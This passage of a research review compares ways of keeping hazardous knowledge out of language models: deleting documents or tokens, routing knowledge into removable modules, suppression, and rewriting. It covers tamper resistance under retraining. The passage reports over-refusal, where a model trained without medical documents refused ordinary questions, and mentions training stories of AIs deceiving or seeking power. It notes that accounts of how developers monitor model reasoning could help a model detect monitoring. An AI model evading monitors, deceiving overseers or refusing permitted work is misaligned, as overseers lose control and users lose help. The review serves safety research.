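| Strong filter | 34.68% | 53% | 24.44% | None |
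| Weak filter | 33.87% | 49% | 26.77% | 16% |

The weak filter seems to have worked slightly better on the robust subset, but each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the difference is within the noise. The disagreement between the two tests is more important. The filtered models kept about half of the knowledge on multiple-choice questions but little or none on the cloze version.

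The multiple-choice figure is probably too high, because deleting biology papers doesn't stop a model from using the shortcuts that remain in the robust subset. If a model that knew nothing about the subject scored 30%, the strong filter would have left 35% of the knowledge instead of 53%. The cloze figure may be too low, since even the unfiltered model scored only 11 points above chance and the test could easily miss partial knowledge. Some of what remained may be ordinary biology that no developer would want to delete.

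Filtering had little effect on the models' general performance. Their average score on four general benchmarks was 55.5% with the strong filter and 57.9% with the weak one, compared with 56.1% for the unfiltered model. Even with the classifier running throughout, filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

Chen and colleagues found a smaller effect at Anthropic. They trained pairs of models that differed only in whether a filter had removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To give both models the same number of documents, they drew the filtered dataset from a larger pool. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, which they describe as a reduction of 33% because they measure it from the 25% that guessing would give:

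(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

Two-thirds of the above-chance score therefore remained. Chen and colleagues give a margin of 0.4 points for each score. If these margins are independent standard errors, the reduction has a standard error of 5 to 6 percentage points. They found no significant loss on tests of general knowledge, science, maths, code or prose at the same filtering threshold.

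The two studies are hard to compare directly because Chen and colleagues covered more kinds of weapon, and their unfiltered model scored much closer to chance, which left less knowledge for a filter to remove. Both studies suggest that K_original and K_deleted differ enough for the choice between deletion and rewriting to matter. But in a model like Chen and colleagues', an R of 0 and an R of 1 would be only 2.9 points of accuracy apart.

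### Why the best classifier failed on real pages

Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents for comparing classifiers, so they made some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote harmless documents by answering ordinary chemistry and biology exam questions. A version of the same model trained only to be helpful wrote harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP. The team then compared the classifiers by F1 score, which is high only if a classifier catches most of the harmful documents and seldom flags harmless ones.

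Claude 3.5 Sonnet, following a written description of what to flag, scored highest, at 0.96 out of 1. A much smaller model that the team had fine-tuned on labelled examples scored 0.94. Running the larger model on the whole training set would have cost too much, so the team scanned everything with the smaller one and tried adding the larger one as a second step. Filtering with both steps worked less well than using the smaller model alone, and slightly raised the score on weapons questions compared with no filtering.

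Chen and colleagues suggest that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. A synthetic document answers a single exam question and is clearly either about weapons or not, while a web page may have one relevant paragraph in a long argument about something else. They also suspect that harm is hard to define in a prompt and easier to learn from examples. Another possible reason is that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless test documents and a closely related model wrote the harmful ones, which may have made them unusually easy for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to sort.

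*Deep Ignorance* anticipated part of this problem. Almost all of its labelled examples were scientific papers, but the same knowledge could appear on the web in other forms. It therefore used a language model to rewrite each relevant paper as a lecture, an exam and an article, and trained the classifier to flag those versions too, on the assumption that they still contained the knowledge. It also added about 75,000 web documents, labelled by a larger language model, so that the training data included some real pages.

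Rathi and Radford randomly changed some of their classifier's labels and trained models on the resulting data. When the labels were mostly right, a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective, while further errors mattered less and less. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by deleting anything that looks even slightly suspicious. This removes a lot of harmless text, but a sufficiently large model can still learn most harmless subjects from what is left, though somewhat less well than it would have with a better classifier.

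### Deleting words instead of documents

Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge because their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show measurable dangerous abilities. They wanted the models to lose medical knowledge but keep knowledge of biology, the most closely related field. They compared deleting whole documents, masking individual medical tokens, and replacing those tokens with a placeholder.

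Suppose again that home-baked bread were dangerous, and that a long travel article about Naples included a baker's recipe. A document filter would have to delete the whole article or keep the recipe, while a token filter could delete only the recipe. In the experiments, when the two methods reduced medical knowledge equally, token filtering reduced knowledge of biology less.

Rathi and Radford express the effect on medicine as a slowdown in computation. They measure how well the filtered model predicts medical text, then estimate how much computation an ordinary model would need to do equally well:

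slowdown = (computation used to train the filtered model) / (computation an ordinary model needs for the same medical loss)

Among the largest models, the one trained with token removal predicted medical text no better than an ordinary model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computation. With document deletion, the fraction was about 1/30.

These ratios correspond to much smaller differences in loss, because loss falls slowly as computation grows. If loss were proportional to computation raised to the power −0.05, for example, a 7,000-fold slowdown would mean a 56% higher loss, and a 30-fold slowdown would mean a 19% higher loss. The ratios also don't measure how much retraining would restore the knowledge. Restoring it usually takes far less computation than pretraining.

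Other tests confirm that the models had lost medical knowledge. The filtered models scored near chance on questions from two medical exams. A language model also graded free-form answers to health questions, and it scored the token-filtered models about ten times lower for correctness than the unfiltered one. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Document deletion harmed these answers less. Token filtering lowered biology scores slightly and did not noticeably change scores on more distant subjects.

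Of these experiments, token removal is the closest to deleting a hazardous core and keeping the text around it, as in the redacted lemon curd post. But Rathi and Radford removed medical language in general, which covers far more than procedures, and left the surrounding text unchanged. Their results therefore don't show how well a model would learn from a document after a developer had deleted its core and a language model had rewritten the rest.

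Token filtering can work without labels for individual tokens. Rathi and Radford trained some token classifiers on labels for whole sentences or documents, and filtering with these was only slightly less effective than filtering with a classifier trained on token labels.

### Keeping the knowledge in a removable module

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to give vetted researchers the deleted knowledge without training a second model. The method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds small groups of neurons to every layer of a network, with one group, or module, for each sensitive subject.

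Ordinary text mainly trains the core, the part of the network that is always active. When the model processes a virology paper, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. Training then always updates the module, but updates the core only some of the time. In the main experiment it updated the core for half of such text. Most of what the model learns about virology should therefore end up in the module. With four subjects, the output of each expanded part of a layer is

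output = E_core(x) + m₁E₁(x) + m₂E₂(x) + m₃E₃(x) + m₄E₄(x)

where x is the input, each E is the calculation that one group of neurons performs, and each m is 1 if the developer keeps that module and 0 if not. Four switches give 16 versions of the model from a single training run.

The main experiment trained a model with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens from each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a relatively rare programming language that stood in for specialised code. Roland and colleagues score a model by its compute ratio, the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to predict the subject equally well. A ratio of 0.6 means that the model does as well as the ordinary one did 60% of the way through training. With a subject's module removed, GRAM came close to a model trained without that subject's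 text. The five filtered models used for comparison took five times as much training as GRAM.

The most useful result for a developer comes from a test in which Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the training data. A filter can't delete unlabelled sensitive text, so the filtered models learned from it and reached an average compute ratio of 0.85 on the subjects they were supposed to lack. GRAM reached 0.60. Its unlabelled text trained the core and all the modules together, but the modules had already specialised, and the team thinks each module absorbed much of what the model learned about that module's subject.

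Judging by the 0.85 figure, a filter that misses half of the documents on a subject may remove far less than half of the knowledge, because the surviving documents repeat much of what was in the others. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports a similar advantage for an earlier version of the method, which removed biology knowledge from a model trained on Wikipedia more effectively than filtering did when the labels contained errors. In practice, though, a classifier probably misses the same kinds of document repeatedly, and Roland and colleagues list such errors as a topic for further research.

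The team repeated the main experiment with models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters. With both GRAM and filtering, larger models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on the removed subjects. But they still did better on those subjects than the smaller models did.

Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, has not used GRAM in any production model and is unsure whether it will. The tests measured only how well the models predicted text, and Roland and colleagues don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The method could in principle also store rewritten procedures in a module, letting a developer keep them for vetted users and remove them for everyone else.

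### Whether retraining restores the knowledge

Deletion does little to protect an open-weight model if a little retraining can restore the missing knowledge. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after pretraining had.

Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text left the filtered models' scores on the biology questions unchanged, but it quickly undid a safeguard that the team had added to an unfiltered model. If filtering had only suppressed the knowledge, we might expect retraining on harmless text to bring some of it back, as it did in the unfiltered model.

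The team acknowledges that 10,000 training steps is not many, and that someone who can run 100 can probably run thousands. It expects good training text to be harder to obtain than computing power. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) raises a more serious objection. Its experiments easily reproduced the apparent resistance in the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model, which still had the knowledge, and suggest that filtering may contribute little or nothing to resistance. A model's slowness to relearn a subject is therefore poor evidence that the knowledge was missing. This objection does not affect the low scores before retraining, which are separate evidence.

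Other experiments also found that deleting documents gave less resistance to retraining. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing document deletion required training on only 1.5 times as much medical text as undoing a method that suppresses knowledge after pretraining, while undoing token removal required 13 times as much.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make relearning harder by suppressing deleted text as well as removing it from the training data. They also used medicine as a stand-in, and first deleted the most strongly medical documents, which made up 20% of the training tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step in the opposite direction to lower the probability the model gave to some of the deleted text. Korbak and colleagues had mixed results with a related penalty on bad text, but they kept that text in the training data.

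A model with about 1 billion parameters trained in this way needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. A model with deletion alone needed 0.10 million, so suppression made relearning take about 20 times as many tokens. In the smallest models, it took only three times as many. But both amounts are tiny, and even the larger is about 0.01% of the tokens used to pretrain the model.

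Retraining on 100,000 tokens could undo deletion here, while 300 million tokens did not in *Deep Ignorance*, probably because the two teams tested different things. Glarou and Jaggi judged whether a model had caught up by how well it predicted medical papers. A model pretrained on web pages can quickly get better at this by picking up the papers' style and vocabulary. *Deep Ignorance* tested models with questions about particular facts. On medical questions, Glarou and Jaggi's suppressed model was still behind the one with deletion alone at the end of retraining, although a token-filtered model did about as badly.

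Suppression also had a cost. The table shows how much each treatment raised the loss on the correct answers to exam questions in the largest models, compared with no filtering:

| Treatment | Medicine | Biology | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 |
| Deletion and suppression | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 |

Most of the damage was to medicine, as Glarou and Jaggi intended, but even deletion alone damaged biology. Classifier errors are also more serious with suppression, because it may train the model against a wrongly flagged document, while deletion only removes it.

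### Refusing questions about a deleted subject

A developer may want a model to refuse questions about a dangerous subject even if the model knows little about it, since a confident wrong answer can also do harm. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, then tested them on new questions of both kinds.

The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and ordinary questions no more often. The model trained with masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model trained without medical documents did badly because it refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

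Rathi and Radford think that a token-filtered model can learn the simple rule of refusing questions that contain words it never learned to predict. Document deletion may blur the distinction between words the model learned and words it didn't, because many medical words survive in documents that pass the filter. If so, the damage came from deleting text in large, imprecise pieces, and a developer who deletes a core carefully might avoid it. The rule would also be little help against a disguised request written in everyday words.

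*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) takes the opposite approach and leaves hazardous knowledge in the model. Its method trains the model to answer hazardous questions only after a special marker and otherwise refuse. The software that runs the model adds the marker, so a user can't get answers by typing it. The paper acknowledges that someone could get around this control, which would be easy with an open-weight model.

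### What deletion leaves open

Deleting hazardous text from the pretraining data changes what a model has stored, but has little effect on its ability to use text supplied in the prompt. *Deep Ignorance* found that both filtered and unfiltered models did well on its 1,000 biology questions when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking, a separate safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, reduced the models' ability to use the abstract. No defense the paper tested withstood someone who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

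The team adds that a model with a search tool may offer limited help, since a person could use the same tool directly. This is less reassuring if the person needs the model to explain what they find. The same weakness could be useful in a closed model, where a developer could delete the knowledge and let trusted users connect the model to a database of the deleted documents.

These experiments tested general medicine, published virology and questions that experts had chosen because they were safe to publish. None measured knowledge of how to build a weapon. Medicine may be unusually easy to delete because many of its words appear nowhere else. Someone could write a dangerous procedure largely in everyday laboratory language, which would be much harder for a filter to separate from harmless text.

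The models were also small by current standards. Filtering worked better on larger models in experiments by Rathi and Radford and by Roland and colleagues, but Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse if much more capable models can learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as unresolved whether larger models need more extensive filtering and whether unsafe abilities can emerge from harmless data that passed the filter.

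Every team also deleted far more than the hazardous details. *Deep Ignorance* removed about one web document in 12, Rathi and Radford removed medical language, and Glarou and Jaggi removed a fifth of their training tokens. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering seems to limit harmful capabilities better when developers apply it to broad domains of knowledge than to narrower behaviours. Deleting only a few quantities and steps would keep more useful science but also leave the model more material for working out what is missing. Similarly, a model that has read thousands of bread recipes can guess that 500 g of flour takes about 320 ml of water without reading the recipe that was deleted.

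Researchers could measure how much of a subject's hazardous core a model can reconstruct from the surrounding text by training three models. The first would train on all the documents, the second on everything except the subject, and the third on everything except the core. If the third model did as badly as the second on questions about the core, deleting only the core would be enough. If it scored close to the first, the developer would have to delete more of the surrounding subject or accept that the model can reconstruct part of the core.

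## Pretraining experiments that rewrite or corrupt text

The deletion experiments measured K_original and K_deleted, two of the three quantities in R. To measure the third, K_rewritten, someone has to pretrain a model on rewritten documents and test it for hazardous knowledge. Several teams have pretrained models on rewritten text, but they tested the models' behavior, not their hazardous knowledge.

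### How Maini and colleagues chose and rewrote pages

The largest of these experiments is Safety Pretraining, for which Maini and colleagues produced about 100 billion tokens of rewritten web text. They had GPT-4o-mini score a sample of pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe) and trained a small classifier on those scores. A language model with 7 billion parameters also scored the pages, and the team kept the higher of the two scores, so a page counts as safe only if both agree. Some of the models they tried as scorers were far too strict, including one that gave a 4 to an article about motorised sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation.

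The scoring instructions mostly concern insults, adult themes, violence and suitability for children. Instructions for illegal or harmful acts get a 5, so a page with open instructions for building a weapon should have become a refusal dialogue. But a virology paper that never mentions weapons could meet every condition for a 0 and then stay in the training data unchanged. The data for the model trained only on the safest pages may therefore have included plenty of dual-use science. *Deep Ignorance* selected documents by their technical vocabulary, whatever their tone, so training on safe pages is not equivalent to its filtering, although Sam and colleagues, who used the same scores, say it is.

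The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 rewrote the pages that scored 1 to 3. The software picked a random format for each page, such as a podcast, a textbook chapter or a chat between two friends, usually for children of about 12. Maini and colleagues first tried a prompt that asked for the main points while "avoiding explicit details", but rejected it because the results often left out critical details. They used GPT-4o to find omissions and improve the wording. Most of the final prompts include an instruction to keep all the core ideas. That is the right aim for a page about the Holocaust, but the rejected prompt would have been safer for a page about a weapon.

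They also counted short phrases about crime, violence and other harms, and found far fewer in the rewritten text than in the original. Such a count detects hostile vocabulary, so it would miss a dangerous recipe written in ordinary cooking terms.

### What Safety Pretraining measured

Maini and colleagues argue that safety training after pretraining is superficial. After such training, ordinary and safety-pretrained models both complied with almost no harmful requests, but a short round of maths training undid much of this in the ordinary model. They conclude that developers should build safety in during pretraining, much as teachers explain violence to children. Deleting unsafe pages seemed to them a poor way to do this, because a model trained only on the safest pages complied with harmful requests even more often than the ordinary model.

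Adding rewritten pages to the safest ones lowered compliance by 10.2 percentage points, which supports rewriting as a way to reduce it. The paper describes the moral lessons, added last, as the largest gain, but they lowered compliance by only 5.1 points. The team added the rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons only in that order, so we can't tell how much each would lower compliance alone.

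Their argument supports rewriting less when applied to knowledge. If later training can't remove what a model learned in pretraining, that is a reason to keep a hazardous procedure out of the pretraining data altogether.

Maini and colleagues did not test hazardous knowledge at all. For their main safety tests, a language model judged whether each output was an example of the harmful behaviour, and its instructions did not ask whether the information was correct. A model that eagerly gave useless instructions could therefore count as unsafe, while one that knew a working procedure and declined to share it would count as safe. Their other tests covered general abilities:

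| Training data | TriviaQA | MMLU | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw web pages | 35.2% | 27.4% | 42.8% |
| Safest pages only | 34.6% | 27.1% | 42.7% |
| Safest and rewritten pages | 33.0% | 28.7% | 43.5% |
| The same with refusals and moral lessons | 33.3% | 28.8% | 42.9% |

MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, is not very informative here because guessing gives 25%. On TriviaQA, adding the rewritten pages slightly lowered the score. This weakens the evidence from Sam and colleagues, whose model answered about twice as many TriviaQA questions when they included both rewritten pages and refusals from the start. The two teams used models of the same size and the same rewritten datasets, but their scores differ so much that they probably ran the test differently. Together, the results do not establish whether models learned facts from the rewritten pages.

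Sam and colleagues add that the best time to introduce the package depends on what a developer wants. With ordinary text generation, the base models were safest when the first 20% or 60% of pretraining used only safe pages. The model trained without the package was the least safe.

### Rewriting compared with deletion on the same text

Maini and colleagues found their 10.2-point drop by comparing a model trained without the pages that scored 1 to 3 with one trained on rewritten versions of them. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) reports a similar comparison with a small corpus in which 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. In one version, a language model rewrote those sentences while preserving their meaning. In another, the researchers deleted them, and in a third they deleted an equal number of harmless sentences.

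Rewriting barely reduced the trained model's bias, while deletion reduced it significantly but slightly harmed performance. Deleting harmless sentences harmed performance by a similar amount and reduced bias less, so the benefit came from removing toxic text, not from shrinking the corpus. The researchers suggest that the rewriting model may have introduced its own style and biases into the text. These results are evidence that rewriting is not always better than deletion for changing a model's dispositions.

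Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had more success with toxicity in *Detoxification for LLM*. They rewrote only the toxic parts of a text and report that the data stayed useful and that models trained on it produced less toxic output. The two findings are compatible, since a model can stop insulting a group and still make prejudiced assumptions about its members.

Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Data Refinement*, describe rewriting in a way that shows how it can include deletion. For each document x, their method looks for a new version y that passes a test h and otherwise changes as little as possible:

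minimise Δ(x, y), subject to h(y) = 1

Here Δ measures the difference between the versions. If h checks only for toxicity, a politely worded weapons recipe passes unchanged. The same method removes particular facts and keeps the rest when h checks for those facts.

They tested this on more than 20,000 sentences containing private information such as identity numbers. A large language model removed 99% of the private items, while a commercial detection service caught 53%. They also tested for false alarms on numerical items, where the model's precision was 80%, so about one in five of the numbers it changed was harmless. A rewriter can therefore remove exact details when told to. Hazardous quantities may be harder to remove, because a quantity such as 320 ml of water looks like any other measurement and lacks the recognisable format of an identity number.

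### Toxic data that made a model easier to steer

Two sets of pretraining experiments give better evidence that text shapes a model's inclinations, although they added text instead of rewriting it.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens of clean web text. They added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, which made up as much as 25% of the data. They expected a model trained on more examples of abuse to represent toxicity more distinctly, which would let a developer suppress it without disturbing other abilities.

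A network can represent a feature, such as toxicity, as a direction in a space with many dimensions. If it has more features than dimensions, some directions must overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of feature i as

Eᵢ = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

where each v is a direction of length 1. The value is 0 if the feature is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies on the same line as one of them. In a tiny network trained on artificial sequences, a rare feature became less entangled as its share of the data grew. In the larger models, simple classifiers could identify toxic text from the network's internal activity more accurately when the training data included 4chan.

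The team then tried steering, which shifts the model's internal activity away from the toxic direction as it generates text. The toxicity scores below run from 0 to 100, and the last column shows the loss on ordinary text (lower is better).

| Model | Toxigen prompts | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| Clean data, medium steering | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
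| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean model with medium steering, and the quality of its language fell less. Training on pairs of better and worse answers also reduced toxicity more in the 4chan model. The benefit peaked when 4chan made up 10% of the training data and shrank at higher shares.

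The evidence on deliberate attacks is weaker. With strong steering, attackers succeeded on 46% of 200 prompts against the clean model and 38.5% against the model pretrained on data that was 10% 4chan. The difference is about 1.5 standard errors, so chance could explain it.

This method works only while the developer controls how the model runs. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can omit or reverse the steering, and would then have a more toxic model. Li and colleagues also measured only toxicity and did not test whether the model could recall specific content from the forum. A clear internal representation of "dangerous chemistry" might help a developer suppress the subject, but the knowledge would remain in the model.

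### Stories about AI that changed a model's choices

*Alignment Pretraining* reports the largest change in disposition. The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and varied only the text about AI. Other language models wrote nearly 15 million documents, including news articles, lectures and science fiction, in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision. In one set the AI behaves well, and in the other it misbehaves, for example by deceiving people or seeking power. Each set made up about 1% of the training tokens for one model.

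Each test question offered a good and a bad action. Some questions matched situations in the documents, and the rest came from textbooks the team had held back. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any assistant training.

| Training data | Matching questions | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
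| Stories of bad AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good AI added | 9% | 6% |

The model trained on good examples still behaved better than the ordinary model after identical assistant training. When both were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, it chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Adding the stories only in the last 1% of training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout.

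Surprisingly, after assistant training, the model trained with stories of bad AI behaved better than the ordinary one. The team trained only one model per condition and used simple two-option questions, so the smaller differences may be unreliable, but the fall from 45% to 9% is too large to dismiss for those reasons.

Factual knowledge changed much less than the model's choices did. After assistant training, the model with good examples throughout scored 51% on MMLU and 10% on PopQA, a test of factual recall, compared with 53% and 11% for the ordinary model. This fits the idea that rewriting changes disposition and leaves knowledge in place, although the team added new stories and did not test whether the model had learned facts from them.

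Many of the good stories resemble a cautionary rewrite in that the AI considers a harmful action and the story explains why it chooses another. A story can teach that lesson without technical detail. The team would still filter some technical text, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, since a model might use them to work out when it is being monitored. The team suggests that the best approach in some cases may be to add good examples, rewrite natural discussion of misbehaviour and delete selected material.

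*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) found that ending pretraining on 500 million tokens of safety text, instead of ordinary web text, made refusals erode less during later training. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the erosion score fell from 11.8 to 7.2.

### Correcting bad advice

*Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) compared deletion and replacement more carefully than the pretraining studies did, but in fine-tuning. Epifano trained a 14-billion-parameter model on a mixture of bad medical advice and ordinary chat. Such training can make a model give misaligned answers to unrelated questions, and this model did so 28.5% of the time. He then either deleted a quarter of the bad answers or replaced the same ones with correct answers. The rate of misaligned answers was 26.8% with deletion and 19.5% with replacement. When he treated half of the bad answers, the rates were 26.3%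 and 14.1%.

This is a weaker argument against deletion than it looks, because correction works by changing the content. The dangerous part of a working weapons procedure is true, so there is nothing to correct. The closest Epifano came to a faithful rewrite was a paraphrase that kept every bad claim. He tried it on a tenth of the bad answers and found no clear benefit, with 29.6% of answers misaligned. He did not try keeping the claims and adding a warning.

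He also tested knowledge separately from behaviour. On medical exam questions, every fine-tuned model scored within one percentage point of the original. The quality of their medical advice, which a language model scored from 0 to 100, varied by more than 50 points.

### Turning true biology into false biology

*Deep Ignorance* kept the subject and scientific style of its biology papers but made their content false. The hope was that a model trained on these errors would know even less than one trained without the papers.

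Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrote a collection of 24,453 documents in two ways. The subtle version looked plausible to non-experts but contained many errors in advanced biology. The radical version kept each paragraph's subject and filled it with misplaced terms from school lessons about cells. Applied to a bread recipe, the two treatments might produce:

> Mix 500 g of rice flour with 25 g of baking soda and 190 ml of cold water, and leave it to rise for four days.

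> Bread is a triangle with three equal sides. Multiply the flour by the yeast to find its area, and bake the remainder at 90 degrees.

The team filtered out the real documents, then mixed the false ones into the last stage of training. The resulting models relearned biology slightly more slowly when an attacker retrained them, but only as measured by multiple-choice tests. On the other tests, the false documents gave no advantage over deletion alone and often raised the biology scores.

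The team offers two explanations. The false documents may have made the models more familiar with biology in general, letting them exploit shortcuts in the test questions. Claude also altered each document separately, so the errors probably didn't add up to a coherent set of false beliefs.

Inconsistency among the rewrites could explain why the result differs from that of Wang and colleagues, whose experiment succeeded. Their documents repeated the same false claims, while separate rewrites might change 320 ml of water to 190 ml in one document and 450 ml in another. Suppose 100 documents contained the right quantity, and rewriting left it in 10 by mistake and spread the other 90 evenly over 30 wrong values. Each wrong value would appear three times, so the right one would still be the most common.

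An appendix to *Deep Ignorance* compares two 1.7-billion-parameter models from Maini and colleagues, one ordinary and one trained on filtered data, so it does not test rewriting. The team attacked both models with 250 harmful requests. On average, the filtered model resisted retraining only slightly better, and it was much easier to attack with a prompt full of examples of compliance. GPT-4o graded the answers for correctness as well as willingness, but the requests covered harmful behaviour in general and did not measure knowledge of weapons. Training on compliant answers that gave wrong instructions was largely ineffective as a defence.

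### The missing comparison

None of these studies measured hazardous knowledge in a model pretrained on faithful rewrites. The closest ones each lack something:

| Study | Deleted and rewrote the same text | Pretraining | Tested relevant knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maini and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* | Yes | Yes | No |
| Epifano | Yes | No | Medical exams only |
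| *Deep Ignorance* | Yes, but made the content false | Yes | Yes |

Researchers could make the comparison safely with invented procedures, such as several thousand recipes for imaginary dishes, planted in ordinary web text. No other page would contain the quantities, so the models could learn them only from the planted documents. The experiment needs five versions of the training data and two controls:

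| Version | Treatment of the planted documents |
|---|---|
| Untouched | Keep them as written |
| Deleted | Put ordinary web text in their place |
| Rewritten once | Add a warning and keep every quantity and step |
| Rewritten five times | Do the same in five different genres |
| Hybrid | Keep the subject and the warning, and delete the quantities and steps |
| Repeated (control) | Include each original five times |
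| Corrupted (control) | Replace the quantities and steps with false ones |

The repeated version shows whether five rewrites teach more than five identical copies, and the corrupted version shows how much familiarity with the subject raises scores. For example, the untouched model might score 60%, the hybrid 46%, the corrupted 45% and the deleted 40%. The hybrid's R would then be 6/20, or 0.3, measured from the deleted model, but 1/15, or 0.07, measured from the corrupted one, so most of its apparent knowledge would be familiarity. The comparison with the corrupted model works only if the false quantities don't appear among the test's wrong answers. Otherwise, the corrupted model will score too low.

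Every model should train on the same number of tokens. If the originals take up 10 million tokens and the five rewrites take up 60 million, every training set should have 60 million tokens set aside, with ordinary text from a shared pool filling whatever is left. The models should also train with the large batches typical of real pretraining, because batch size affects how much paraphrasing helps.

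To test disposition, they would give all the models the same refusal training, using examples from other subjects, and then ask for the planted recipes. They should record separately whether a model tries to answer and whether the answer is right, because otherwise a model that tries but doesn't know the recipe would look the same as one that does. They should also ask harmless questions about similar dishes, since *Mark, Don't Erase* reports that models refuse more precisely when they retain more of the hazardous subject. They should test knowledge both before the refusal training and after trying to undo it.

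The competing views predict different results:

| View | Knowledge | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting preserves the core | R near 1 for one rewrite, 1 or more for five, and near 0 for the hybrid | Lower after rewriting than with untouched documents |
| Warnings keep facts out of reach | R near 0 for rewrites, even after retraining on unrelated questions | Lower after rewriting |
| Rewriters lose the details | R well below 1 for one rewrite and higher for five | No clear prediction |
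| Models need exposure to harm | No clear prediction | Higher after deletion than after rewriting |
| Toxic text is best removed | No clear prediction | Lower after deletion than after rewriting |

Comparing refusals by the hybrid and the fully rewritten version would also show whether a model has to know a procedure to refuse to give it. An experiment with invented recipes can't measure how well a model would reconstruct a real core from related science, so the researchers would need to repeat it with a real stand-in such as medicine.

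Compute is an obstacle at larger sizes. Each model in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 GPU-hours, so training seven versions three times each would take about 420,000. Li and colleagues' smaller models took at most 12 hours on 16 GPUs, so the total at that size would be about 4,000 GPU-hours. But models of that size gained little from changes of genre in Lee and colleagues' experiments, so results from them could understate how much a large model learns from rewrites. A reasonable compromise would be to train all seven versions at 1 billion parameters and repeat the untouched, deleted, rewritten and hybrid versions at about 7 billion.

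## Released models trained without hacking data or viral sequences

The deletion experiments used research models, most of them small. A few developers have also released models trained on data that left out hazardous material. None of these developers tested rewriting, so their releases don't provide a value for K_rewritten. The releases give some idea of how much deletion changes a model's hacking ability, its knowledge of written biology, and its predictions about DNA and proteins. Where deletion changes little, the choice between deleting and rewriting matters less.

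### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and said it would publish the weights by 4 November. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training.

Moonshot noticed that its model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as post-training grew, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company traced the improvement to security tasks in reinforcement learning and to security material scattered through the data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks. It wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would push the limits of what AI can do in hacking, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026).

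Both stages came after pretraining, so K3 presumably retained whatever it had learned about hacking from its original web text. This made the treatment weaker than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, which filtered the data from the start.

To measure the effect, Moonshot compared the released model with a version trained without the removal. The test gives a model the source code of a real program, the compiled program and a short hint, and asks it to exploit a recently disclosed flaw. A task counts as solved if one of three attempts succeeds. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, also gives scores for K3 and a rival open model:

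| Model | Tasks solved | Nearest number out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro, security data kept | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |

The test is Moonshot's own and unpublished, so outsiders can't inspect the tasks. But all four scores match a whole number of tasks out of 21, so the test probably has 21 tasks or a multiple of 21. If it has 21, removing the data lowered the model's score by two tasks. Assuming the two scores are independent, the difference of 9.5 percentage points has a standard error of about 11 points, so chance could easily explain it. With 42 tasks, the standard error would still be about 8 points.

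Allowing three attempts could also hide a loss of reliability. If all tasks were equally hard and attempts were independent, a model that succeeded on 54% of its attempts would score about 90%, and one that succeeded on 43% would score about 81%. The removal may therefore have had a larger effect than the headline figures suggest, or no effect. The gap between K3 and the released model is much too large to be due to chance.

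### Why hacking ability may survive deletion

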